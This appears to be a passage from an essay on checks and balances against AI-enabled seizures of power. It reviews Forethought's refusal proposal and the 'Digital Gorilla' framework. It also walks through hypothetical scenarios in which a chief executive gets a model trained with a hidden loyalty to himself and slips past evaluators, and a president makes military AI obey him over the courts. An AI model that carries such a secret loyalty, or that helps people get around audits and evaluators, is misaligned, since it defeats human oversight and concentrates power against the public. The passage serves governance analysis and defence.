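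Forethought suggests that AI systems that do AI research should refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty into a model or bypass security. This may be the most valuable refusal, because a chief executive who relies on AI to train the next model would need its help to remove the other refusals. He might get around this refusal by using an older model or a few loyal engineers.

If governments wrote all the rules instead, a president could require models to obey him. It would be safer for a legislature to set a short public list of things that no model may help with, even one that a company uses only internally or supplies to the state. Developers could add stricter rules of their own, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Evaluators would check that the models in use had been trained on the published rules.

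### *The Digital Gorilla*

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want to redesign the whole system of checks. They treat AI systems that make important decisions at large scale as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems already affect who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment, often without much human involvement. They do not claim that such systems are conscious or should count as persons.

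In this scheme, each actor can have five kinds of power: control of resources, control of information, influence over what people believe, recognised authority, and physical force. Governments should monitor how these shift and intervene when one actor gains too much.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues follow Madison in combining local and central checks. Communities could veto the use of AI in their area, and public, private and open-source developers would compete. Central bodies could demand documents under threat of punishment, and the law would bar AI from decisions on matters such as criminal sentencing and asylum claims.

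Their best proposal is that an AI system's authority to make decisions should expire unless somebody renews it. Suppose a government introduces AI surveillance during an epidemic. If the authority expires, the government has to win a vote to keep the surveillance, whereas otherwise opponents would have to win a vote to end it. That makes the limit on the system's authority harder to remove, provided the legislature is still independent.

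One example shows how much checks on AI depend on people being able to see what it does. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to set grades for pupils whose exams it had cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and public anger soon forced the government to abandon it. Every pupil could see the grade and compare it with what teachers had expected, whereas people put on a watch list by a secret police system can't see the decision or check it.

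The weakest part of the scheme is counting AI as a separate actor. An AI system that does whatever a chief executive wants adds to the executive's power rather than balancing it. Counting the company and its AI as two actors could make power seem more evenly spread than it is. If AI systems did act independently, it is unclear why they would restrain the other three actors for the public's benefit.

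Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues don't settle who is accountable for harm, which they leave to later work. They suggest measuring things such as market concentration to decide when to intervene, but they don't say what level should trigger intervention. Their proposals also assume a liberal democracy and so offer little to most of the world's people. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

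### A chief executive's attempt

In one hypothetical scenario, set a few years from now, the chief executive of a leading AI developer wants its next model to be secretly loyal to him. AI systems do most of the company's research, and the army is about to buy the new model.

He starts by telling the research systems to build in the loyalty. If the company has trained them to refuse, he needs a version that doesn't, and the rules require three people to approve its use. If he appointed all three, he probably gets it. If one of them answers to somebody else, he has to persuade that person or find another way to get access, and either might expose him.

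If he gets the version he wants, METR's current access at Anthropic might be enough to uncover the plan, because evaluators who can use the internal tools and talk freely with staff could notice an unexplained training run. Evaluators who could examine only one run and talk only to approved staff would probably miss it. The White House Accord wouldn't stop him, and the reporting laws would do little, since he wouldn't report himself, but a compulsory audit might find the gap in the records.

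If nobody notices that a model is secretly loyal to one man, the army buys it. The army's own tests may miss the loyalty too, so the number of suppliers it uses matters a good deal. If his model runs a fifth of the army's machines, the rest of the army can still resist him. If it runs all of them, and the police use it too, the government can no longer arrest him.

### A head of government's attempt

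A president might want the army's AI systems to obey him even when a court has ruled against him. He could classify the project and openly tell the developer what he wants, so he wouldn't need a hidden loyalty.

Evaluators can't enter a president's classified AI project without clearance from his own officials. European law exempts military systems, and state attorneys general have no authority over the army. The company supplying the AI could refuse, as Anthropic did, but he could go to a competitor. If every developer had trained its models to refuse illegal orders, he would need engineers to retrain one. Some of them might resign or tell a member of Congress, so the training would at least slow him down.

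Congress could refuse to pay for the systems, or a court could order the army to stop using them. Either check would work if officers still commanded most of the force and were willing to obey the law, but not if the president alone already controlled the systems.

The checks most likely to stop the president are therefore those Congress writes into law before the army buys the machines. Forethought recommends that the army buy its AI from several suppliers, and that no one person be able to direct enough of it to carry out a coup. Congress could also require the consent of people the president can't dismiss before anyone changes whose orders the machines follow, and let its own inspectors check that the systems in service match the versions they tested. The president could still break these rules, but he would have to involve people who could refuse or warn Congress while human officers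 still commanded most of the army.
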